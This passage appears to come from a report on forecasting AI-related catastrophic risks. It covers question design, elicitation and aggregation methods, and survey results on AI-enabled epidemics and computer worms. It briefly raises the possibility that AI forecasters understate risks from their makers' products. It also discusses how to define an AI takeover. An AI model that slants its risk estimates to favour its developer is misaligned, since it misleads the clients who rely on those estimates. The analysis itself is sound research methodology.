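The models' risk estimates average 4.5% for their own makers' products and 6.5% for the rival's. Each average includes each product once and each model once, so the 2-point gap can't be explained by one product being riskier or one model giving higher estimates overall. A real test would need many questions, and it couldn't detect a bias that all developers' models share, such as a tendency to understate AI risk in general.

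Sellers of AI forecasts can also have financial conflicts of interest. Mantic adapts other laboratories' models, and its investors include Microsoft's venture fund and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. xAI and Google DeepMind have entered their own systems in ForecastBench. Anthropic won't accept outside reviewers with a financial stake in the company, and a client could apply the same standard to sellers. At a minimum, the seller should disclose its investors and every model it uses.

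### Ten systems, one opinion

Forecasts from several AI sellers may not be independent, because the sellers may use similar models. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all said they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If ten equally accurate systems make errors with a correlation of 0.8, their average is equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that they're right.

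Adding weaker systems can also make the combined forecast worse. In the summer tournament, the team of ten bots nearly matched the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A client would do better with a few strong systems built on different companies' models. The maker of the best-placed open-source bot in spring included xAI's Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models.

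Human panelists consult AI as well. Riviere treats Mantic's system as another professional forecaster whose forecasts can improve his own. This is sensible, but if the whole panel does it, the client could mistake one model's forecast for agreement between people and machines. Panelists should record a first forecast before they look at any AI system's answer.

### Dividing the work and testing the division

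For questions that resolve within a few months, an AI system should make the first forecast and update it as news arrives. People should then review any forecast that is close enough to a break-even point to affect a decision. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes that AI forecasters can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or are too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Reviewers should check for these faults first.

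People should remain responsible for conditional forecasts and for estimates of the risk of catastrophe over decades, while AI systems find base rates and check the answers for consistency. People haven't proved accurate on such questions either, but a client can question a panel about its reasons, and several people with different backgrounds are less likely to share one model's mistakes. If the forecast is about an AI developer, that developer's model can help with research but shouldn't supply the estimate.

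The client can test this arrangement on about 100 live questions from its own field, including some on AI progress. For each question, it would collect the panel's forecast, the system's forecast, and the panel's revised forecast after seeing the system's. If the revised forecasts are no better than the system's alone, the panel adds cost but no accuracy on those questions. With 100 questions, though, a difference in Brier score of less than about 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from luck. A test of conditional questions needs a larger set, because they can be scored only when the condition comes true. If that happens a third of the time, 150 questions will yield about 50 results.

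The seller should keep the system unchanged during the test and tell the client when it later switches to a new model. The client should then repeat the test with new questions, since the new model may have learned the answers to the old ones.

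## Turning a risk into questions that can be scored

Suppose an AI developer worries that its model might help someone cause a large epidemic, and two panelists both put the chance at 1%. One may be thinking of a thousand deaths next year and the other of a million deaths by 2050, so the matching numbers don't show that they agree. The developer has to ask about a specific event, with a threshold, a deadline and a source for deciding whether it happened. If the developer wants to know how much AI adds to the danger, the question also has to include a condition about AI.

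### Rewriting one worry

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of this worry. The last column of the table follows FRI's question, except for the source, which is only an example.

| Part | In the worry | In the question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model helps someone cause an epidemic | People cause an epidemic |
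| Threshold | "Large" | More than 100,000 deaths |
| Deadline | None | During 2028 |
| Source | None | The World Health Organization's death count, with a named panel to rule on the cause |
| Condition | None | AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test in early 2026 |

The event's definition doesn't mention AI, because investigators might never learn whether the person who caused an epidemic had used a model. FRI asked about any epidemic that people cause, with and without assumptions about what AI can do. The XPT's question on extinction caused by AI had to define the cause. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the question counted events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before.

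Even "people cause an epidemic" can be disputed, since scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. The question should state who decides the cause, how sure they must be, and what happens if they haven't decided by a certain date.

Otherwise, forecasters will include the chance of a failed measurement in their answers. FutureSearch's AI system gave Astral Codex Ten four reasons for its 7% forecast on respiratory infections. One was that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. A philanthropist who wanted to know how likely colds were to halve would instead have received the probability that they would halve and that somebody could prove it.

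A precise rule can also exclude something the client cares about. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a foreign company that relied on them would have wanted it to count. Before a client sends out a question, it should write several imaginary news stories and decide whether each one would count.

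### The biological risk study

FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how thirteen possible AI abilities would change the risk. The table shows some of the experts' median answers. The generalists' estimates of these effects were similar.

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
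| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. They removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, but only in the influenza scenario. The 1.5% and 0.4% figures come from two different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of safeguards.

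Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025.

This seems to imply that the risk is now 1.5%. A single person who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% could have thought the condition was at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once the condition came true, that person should have moved to 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later FRI survey of 77 forecasters in which the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though FRI had widened the event to include epidemics that cost $1 trillion. The later panel included different people, and some may have decided that the test was weaker evidence about real epidemics than the first panel had assumed. A client should therefore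 ask the panel again when a condition comes true, instead of relying on the earlier conditional forecast.

The later survey also included a question that FRI could score within months. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks and randomly chose which could use AI as well as the internet. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

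| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was small enough to be due to chance. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

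Tying a rare disaster to a trial like this lets a client score the panel on the same subject, but it does much less to establish how large the risk is. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, fairly close to everyone else's.

### Cyber risk and the measurement of damage

For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with FRI on a similar survey about worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. The condition was that a study at the end of 2025 would find that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop the powerful exploits that such attacks need. This is a good condition because it specifies the people, their time limit and the share who succeed. Each wave of the survey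 had only 17 to 21 respondents.

If that condition were met and developers released the models openly without safeguards, the median expert estimated a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster estimated 15%. These were about 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the condition. As in the biological study, the ability may be arriving earlier than forecast. The median respondents expected it around 2030, but after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that an openly released model as capable as Mythos would have that ability.

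They also estimate that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion, and say these were plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever. If they are right, none of the older worms that Sentinel based its forecast on reached the $15 billion threshold, and the base rate is zero instead of nearly 12% a year. So before anyone forecasts, a client has to choose whose damage estimates will count.

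The question's format also caused trouble. Respondents divided their probabilities among bands of total damage, and the median expert gave 0.095% to the band from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. If damage in that band is counted at its midpoint, this probability adds about $5 billion to the expected damage for the year, whereas large worms have historically cost roughly $1 billion a year. The median expert's expected damage came to about $15 billion even without better AI, which Halstead and Righetti consider implausible. Respondents could see and correct the expected damage their answers implied, but a client should show the historical average beside it.

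Many questions use a threshold of either deaths or money, and a disaster that meets one can be very different from a disaster that meets the other. The figures below come from LEAP, the later biological survey and AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI forecasts.

| Question | Deaths | Or damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
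| Later biological survey | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The LEAP superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, but an accident that killed 50 people would count as that event even if it cost very little. An insurer therefore shouldn't read the 70% as the chance of a $100 billion loss.

### Splitting the risk into steps

Decomposition means dividing an event into steps, estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities. A developer could use it, for example, to estimate the chance that misuse of its model will cause a $100 billion loss.

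| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone gets around the model's safeguards | 60% |
| That person uses it to attempt a major attack | 30% |
| The attack works | 20% |
| It costs at least $100 billion | 10% |
| All four | 0.36% |

The $200 million safeguard breaks even at 0.4%, so on these figures the developer wouldn't buy it. If the third step were 25% instead of 20%, the total would be 0.45% and it would. The developer now knows to ask network defenders about the third step, which it wouldn't have learned from a single estimate of the whole risk.

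Critics object that multiplying many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. One cause is that people estimate each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow. Each of three steps has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Taken alone, each step has a 31% chance, and multiplying these gives 0.31³, or 3%. But the steps tend to happen together, so the chance of all three is actually 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or 15%. A careful forecaster would say 31% for the first step, 64% for the second given the first, and 78% for the third given the first two, because each success is evidence that progress is fast.

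People also hesitate to say 98%. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, the chance of all ten is 82%, but a cautious panel that says 90% for each step would get 35%. And a chain covers only one route. The developer's four steps, for example, leave out theft of the model, which would make its safeguards irrelevant.

The gap can matter. Carlsmith's reviewers gave 1% for the whole argument, but their estimates for its six steps multiplied to 0.2%. The lower figure isn't always the wrong one, though. Halstead and Righetti multiplied estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage, and found that the AI ability in their condition would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage. The median expert's direct estimates implied an extra $52 billion, and the median superforecaster's implied $23 billion. Some of the difference arises because the calculation covered only the first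 major worm of the year, but the direct estimates also started from that implausible baseline.

A client should break the risk into no more than about five steps and also ask for the chance of the same outcome by any other route. Each panelist should give an overall probability before seeing the product of their step probabilities. If the two differ a lot, the panelist should explain which one they believe.

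### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

A client choosing a policy usually wants to know what the policy would cause. But a conditional forecast covers only the cases in which the condition comes true, and those may differ from the other cases in more than the condition. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Democrats might win an election because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad afterwards. A forecaster would then be right to expect a worse economy if they win, even if their victory did no harm.

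Model releases have the same problem, because developers are more likely to release models that look safe. Suppose a developer's next model is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| Next model | Chance of release | Risk of a major attack if released | Risk if held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Strong | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The model is weak in nine-tenths of the cases in which the developer releases it, so the risk given release is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. It is strong in most of the cases in which the developer holds it back, and the risk given holding back is 3.7%. Releasing the model whatever its strength would give an average risk of 5.5%, and always holding it back would give 2.5%. Release therefore raises the risk, though a careless reader would conclude from the 1.9% and 3.7% figures that it halves it.

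The remedy is to hold constant the factors that influence the decision. The developer could ask forecasters about a model with a stated score on a cyberattack test, first assuming it is released and then assuming it is held back for an unrelated reason, such as a lawsuit over its name. FRI did part of this by holding AI's ability constant when it asked about biological safeguards. But a world whose major economies all require DNA screening might also have better public health systems, so the fall in the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4% may not be entirely due to the safeguards.

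Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that they could approximate a causal forecast by adding more conditions. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

An indicator can give a client early warning of a risk without causing it, just as a falling barometer is useful to a sailor even though it doesn't cause the storm. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed links that weren't causal for this reason. The virology test is one such indicator, because a model that passes it is probably good at many other things, and those other abilities may account for most of the added risk.

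### Finding questions that would change a forecast

A client worried about AI risk by 2100 needs earlier events to watch. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which events would substantially change that estimate. The answers form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how much the forecast would change if an event happened. The team turned the answers into 75 questions.

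Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. An event is informative if it would change someone's mind and has a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 11%, while its absence would lower it to 1%. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so the average change is about 0.1 percentage points.

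McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning that a gap this large would arise about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Even their best question, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, would resolve only 6.34% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

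Only eight people took part, all of them relatively sceptical about AI extinction, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Until the questions resolve, nobody will know whether these people change their minds as much as they expected to. Still, the method gives a client a reason not to copy popular questions from a website, because questions about concrete harm from AI made up 20% of the interview topics but only 7% of those on the platforms.

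The interviews also produced good examples of precise wording. One expert's worry about AI taking over the running of a country became a list of events that an outsider could count, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months. The writers adjusted such thresholds so that the answer wouldn't be almost certain either way.

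The work was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A client with a narrower subject could probably start by interviewing five people, including some who disagree with each other about the risk.

### Defining acceleration and catastrophe

Some ideas are hard to define even with much effort. For a pilot study, METR (2025) and FRI asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much relative growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an older one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

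Deciding whether two models perform equally well would take a panel of experts. METR's question had a threshold and a deadline, but it relied on a hypothetical panel, so there was nobody to settle it.

The experts gave the tripling a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed. A client learns little from a condition that forecasters already expect to be met. Assuming that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long tasks, for example, made little difference because many forecasters expected that anyway.

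The groups remained far apart on what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a Covid-scale disaster and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a tripling, or even a tenfold acceleration, didn't close the gap. In their written reasons, experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what the condition meant, and METR could have reduced it by stating in the question whether AGI existed.

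"Existential catastrophe" has caused a longer dispute. For its eight-week debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, FRI wanted a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It couldn't write satisfactory rules for a permanent dystopia, so it settled on extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

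One critic objected that this leaves out an AI takeover in which most people survive, and suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill everyone if they wanted to. FRI's chief executive agreed that takeover needed a better definition. FRI had also asked when AI would displace humanity as the main force in the world, but its definition of displacement included futures in which people happily chose to follow AI advisers, so the concerned group's median date of 2045 was not necessarily a forecast of disaster.

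The choice of definition changes the size of the disagreement. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a difference of a factor of about 170. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the estimates were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. A client would do better to ask about mass death and loss of human control separately, as FRI now does in AIRO, than to try to settle what counts as existential. Readers can then decide for themselves how bad each outcome would be.

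### Vague safety frameworks

A client may want to know whether a company will keep the promises in its safety framework, but some of those promises are too vague to score. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write forecasting questions from the frameworks that developers had published by early 2025. Google DeepMind listed protections that it "may" apply, so it could apply none of them and still keep its word. OpenAI promised that, if a model reached its critical level of risk, it would "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems, which could mean reassigning ten people or a thousand. Anthropic promised to make it "unlikely" that attackers other than governments could steal its models, but didn't give a probability or say who would judge it.

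The essay's solution was to count only statements that followed words such as "will" or "commit to", and to read them as leniently as possible. Anthropic would break its promise on theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders considered a theft "not unlikely" and then did nothing about it. That is clear enough to score, but a company could have terrible security and still pass if its leaders thought a theft unlikely. For one question, the essay instead used the appointment of people with safety expertise to Anthropic's board, which is easier to verify.

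A better question would depend on a test rather than the company's opinion. The client could ask whether an independent team of ten security specialists, given three months and $1 million, would manage to copy the model. This question would have a clear answer if the developer allowed the test, and a refusal would also be informative. Developers could help by including numbers and naming assessors in their frameworks.

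### Faults to look for in a draft

Combining several requirements in one question is an easy mistake. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) concerned attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. A forecaster could expect a devastating attack and still give a low probability, because governments may not identify the attacker by then. A client who cares mainly about the damage should ask about the damage first and about the attacker in a separate question.

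Clients can find many faults in draft questions by asking four or five people, or several AI systems, to answer them and give reasons for each answer.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A key word has two meanings | The answers form two clusters, and the reasons describe different events |
| The question combines several requirements | Most of the reasoning is about the requirement that matters least to the client |
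| The source may not exist or may report late | People discuss whether anyone will publish the data |
| The threshold is too high or too low | Nearly everyone answers below 1% or above 99% |
| People ignore the deadline | Moving it ten years later hardly changes the answers |
| The condition is almost certain already | The answers are the same with and without it |
| The condition reveals something else about the world | The reasons explain how it came about instead of what it would cause |
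| The steps aren't conditional on one another | Their product is far below the direct estimate |
| The highest damage band is too wide | The expected loss is many times the historical average |
| The summary describes a different question | A panelist doesn't recognize their own answer in it, as could have happened with the early LEAP result that the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise |

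## Eliciting and combining the probabilities

Once the questions are ready, the client has to decide how to collect the panel's answers and combine them into one figure. Five people who answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% have a median of 1% and a mean of 5.3%. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 2%, the client would buy it using the mean but not the median.

### The order of a session

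Panelists usually make private estimates, exchange reasons, and revise their estimates privately before the organizer combines them. The first estimates have to be private because people drift towards the first number they hear. If one of nine panelists speaks first and the other eight move halfway towards that person's answer, the first speaker's estimate gets 56% of the weight in the group's average instead of 11%.

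*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 that followed this order. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy discussed an AI system that would make AI research ten times faster. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system, assuming that someone in the US would build it by the end of 2035.

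The session began with forecasting training, meant mainly for the policy experts, and a discussion of unclear points in the questions. Participants privately entered their first estimates and reasons in an app. The organizers then revealed all the answers under pseudonyms and showed data on 35 past American technologies in five reference classes. The government had led 23% of the past AI developments but 78% of the very expensive projects, so a participant's estimate could depend heavily on which class they thought was most relevant. After a guided discussion, everyone gave a final estimate.

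The average estimate was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. The organizers concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, partly because the first estimates explained 90% of the variation in the final ones. That statistic doesn't measure a shift that everyone shares. If all eleven people had raised their estimates by ten points, it would have been 100%. Eight of the eleven did raise their estimates because of the historical data, though most changes were small. A client should therefore also record the group's average at each stage. It should show participants the historical data and one another's answers in separate stages, because the workshop presented both in the same phase, which made their effects hard to tell apart.

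Discussion helps catch mistakes even if nobody changes their view of the world. Several participants had misread a question about military control, which invalidated their early answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people in the XPT sometimes revised a forecast when a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. But when an expert cited a philosopher's estimate and a superforecaster dismissed it as one man's opinion, the argument made no progress. In their first private forecasts, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and its AI experts put it at 6%. Months later the figures were 0.38% and 3%, so the experts' estimate had fallen from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

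### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually without meeting. The traditional aim is consensus, but organizers can stop without reaching it, as MIT did in its survey of AI risks.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer variant. Panelists research the question and answer privately, discuss their differences, and then answer privately again. They don't have to agree, because the organizer combines the final answers mathematically, normally by taking their mean. The 2025 workshop used IDEA because its organizers thought a consensus on such a hard question was implausible and would give a false sense of certainty.

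There isn't much evidence that either method works for distant events. The workshop's organizers found only two studies suggesting that Delphi can be accurate over decades, and IDEA is too new for anyone to have checked. The choice therefore depends mostly on practical matters. IDEA suits a panel of about ten, because people can ask each other what they meant and get an immediate answer. Delphi is better for hundreds of experts, or for people who wouldn't speak freely in front of each other, such as employees of rival AI developers.

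### Rewarding forecasts about distant events

Tournaments usually pay people for accuracy, which is impractical for questions that won't be settled until 2100. Reciprocal scoring lets the organizer pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organizer splits skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. People who expect the other group to look hard for the truth should do the same, since that is the best way to match its answer.

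Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters could also match each other without doing any work. Suppose three people will win a prize if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them would gain by answering differently. This strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research anyway and everyone expects research to lead to the same answer. The second condition doesn't hold for AI catastrophe, because people who have studied the subject for years disagree by a factor of ten or more.

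The method did well in a randomized test on ordinary questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases and oil prices, that would be known within a month. One group could win $100 for being close to the actual results, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third in a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters also competed on accuracy. The table shows two measures of each group's median error, on a standardized scale where lower is better. The first uses only people's middle estimates, and the second uses the whole range they gave.

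| Group | Middle estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Random prize | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for matching the results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the results on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both accuracy prizes did better than the random draw. This is good evidence that people try to be accurate when their reward depends on matching skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence for AI risk, where forecasters can't look up the answer as they could with last week's oil price.

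Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ones for contact tracing and for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

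The same forecasters expected 280,000 Americans to die from Covid in 2020, but nearly 379,000 did. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost three times as many people had died by the end of September. Two groups can agree closely on which policies work best and still make the same large error in estimating the size of the problem.

Conformity is the most serious worry. Suppose a panelist believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. The panelist gets the highest reward for answering 1%, so the client never learns of the 10% estimate. Someone with private information has the same incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If the other team has 50 people and each has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. With ten people, a more likely size for a commission,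 it is 35%. After the Covid exercise, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, can also change which forecasters a client trusts. The 20% of XPT superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the median for all the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Reciprocal scoring would give these people lower scores even if they were right about AI.

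A client can keep most of the benefit by asking each panelist for two numbers, their own estimate and a prediction of the other group's median. It should pay panelists for the accuracy of the prediction but use their own estimates as the forecast. Panelists then have a reason to study the other group's arguments without hiding their own view. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes extending the method to other hard-to-score things, such as how insightful an explanation is and how much a safeguard would help.

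### Why small probabilities are hard to state

The question format greatly changed people's answers in FRI's public survey on extinction, possibly because most people have little practice with chances below 1%. When asked for a percentage, people gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. FRI then showed them the odds of about ten events for comparison, including dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

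Neither set of answers deserves much trust. People filling in a percentage may treat 1% or 2% as the smallest respectable answer, while people who have just read a list of rare events, including ones about lightning and presidents, may think a tiny number is expected. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, in which case multiplying their answers by the harm a disaster would cause would be meaningless. Well-informed people can have the same trouble. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

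Comparison events can help people estimate small probabilities. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would be caused by a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But one good guess doesn't prove that the method works. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, researchers found that answers depended strongly on whether people filled in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", even when they were given comparison risks. In another test, people who marked their answer on a visual scale, with or without part of it magnified, gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% than people who wrote a number in a blank space. The scales remove some careless answers, but this doesn't show that the remaining ones are right.

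FRI has also been testing different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. By 2024, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether this would hold up. Nobody had tried the comparison events on superforecasters or AI experts.

Until there is better evidence, a client should ask each panelist for the same probability in two formats, a percentage and a number of cases in 100,000. It should also provide comparison events with probabilities from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, a range that extends above and below any plausible answer, so that the list doesn't push estimates up or down. If a panelist answers 2% in one format and 5 in 100,000 in the other, the answers differ by a factor of 400, and the panelist should explain which one they mean.

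Panelists with extremely low estimates also need to allow for being wrong about their reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny probability is suspect if the argument behind it is much more likely than that to contain a flaw. They use calculations of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Suppose someone has an argument that puts a risk at 1 in 15 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then

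0.999 × 1/15,000,000 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

### Combining five answers

Suppose the five panelists have checked their answers and still give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.3% and the median is 1%.

To compute the geometric mean of odds, the organizer first converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). The organizer then averages the natural logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability.

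| Probability | Odds | Logarithm of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | −6.91 |
| 0.5% | 0.00503 | −5.29 |
| 1% | 0.01010 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.05263 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25000 | −1.39 |
| Average | | −4.23 |

The odds with a logarithm of −4.23 are about 0.0146, and 0.0146/1.0146 is 1.4%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities, which Sentinel uses, also comes to 1.4% here. But the same method gives 94.4% for the chance that the event does not happen, so the two figures add up to only 96%. With the geometric mean of odds, the two figures always add up to 100%.

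These methods react very differently to one person's answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The lowest becomes 1 in a million | 5.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| The highest becomes 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 2.0% |

The mean is the right choice if the panelists disagree about how the world works and the client can't tell who is right. If each of the five is equally likely to have the correct probability, the client's own probability should be 5.3%, and that is the number to multiply by the size of the loss. Using 1% instead would largely disregard the panelist who said 20%. The drawback of the mean is that this panelist's answer accounts for three-quarters of it, so a single careless answer can decide the result.

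The median limits the effect of careless answers. It suits large surveys, panels whose members may be exaggerating to influence a policy, and any group that seems unable to express small probabilities. In the XPT, the median was also much more accurate than a typical individual. But it doesn't reflect how high the most worried members' estimates are, and it can jump when a divided panel gains or loses one member.

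The geometric mean of odds makes sense when the panelists broadly agree about how the world works and their errors are mostly multiplicative, as when one person's estimate is three times too high and another's is three times too low. Near-term questions with good base rates are often like this. The geometric mean is a poor choice when a panelist might answer 1 in a million without much thought, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

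The choice of averaging method matters much less for ordinary probabilities. For answers of 20%, 30% and 50%, the mean is 33%, the median is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 32%. The 2025 workshop's organizers tried several more complicated methods on their forecasts, and the results hardly changed. For a rare disaster, if the panel is small and has reconciled its answers in both formats, a client should use the mean as its main figure and publish the median beside it.

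### Weighting people by test questions

All three methods give everyone equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. The organizer knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, each expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The true value should fall below the lowest or above the highest on about 2 questions in 20.

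Each expert gets a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. They also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

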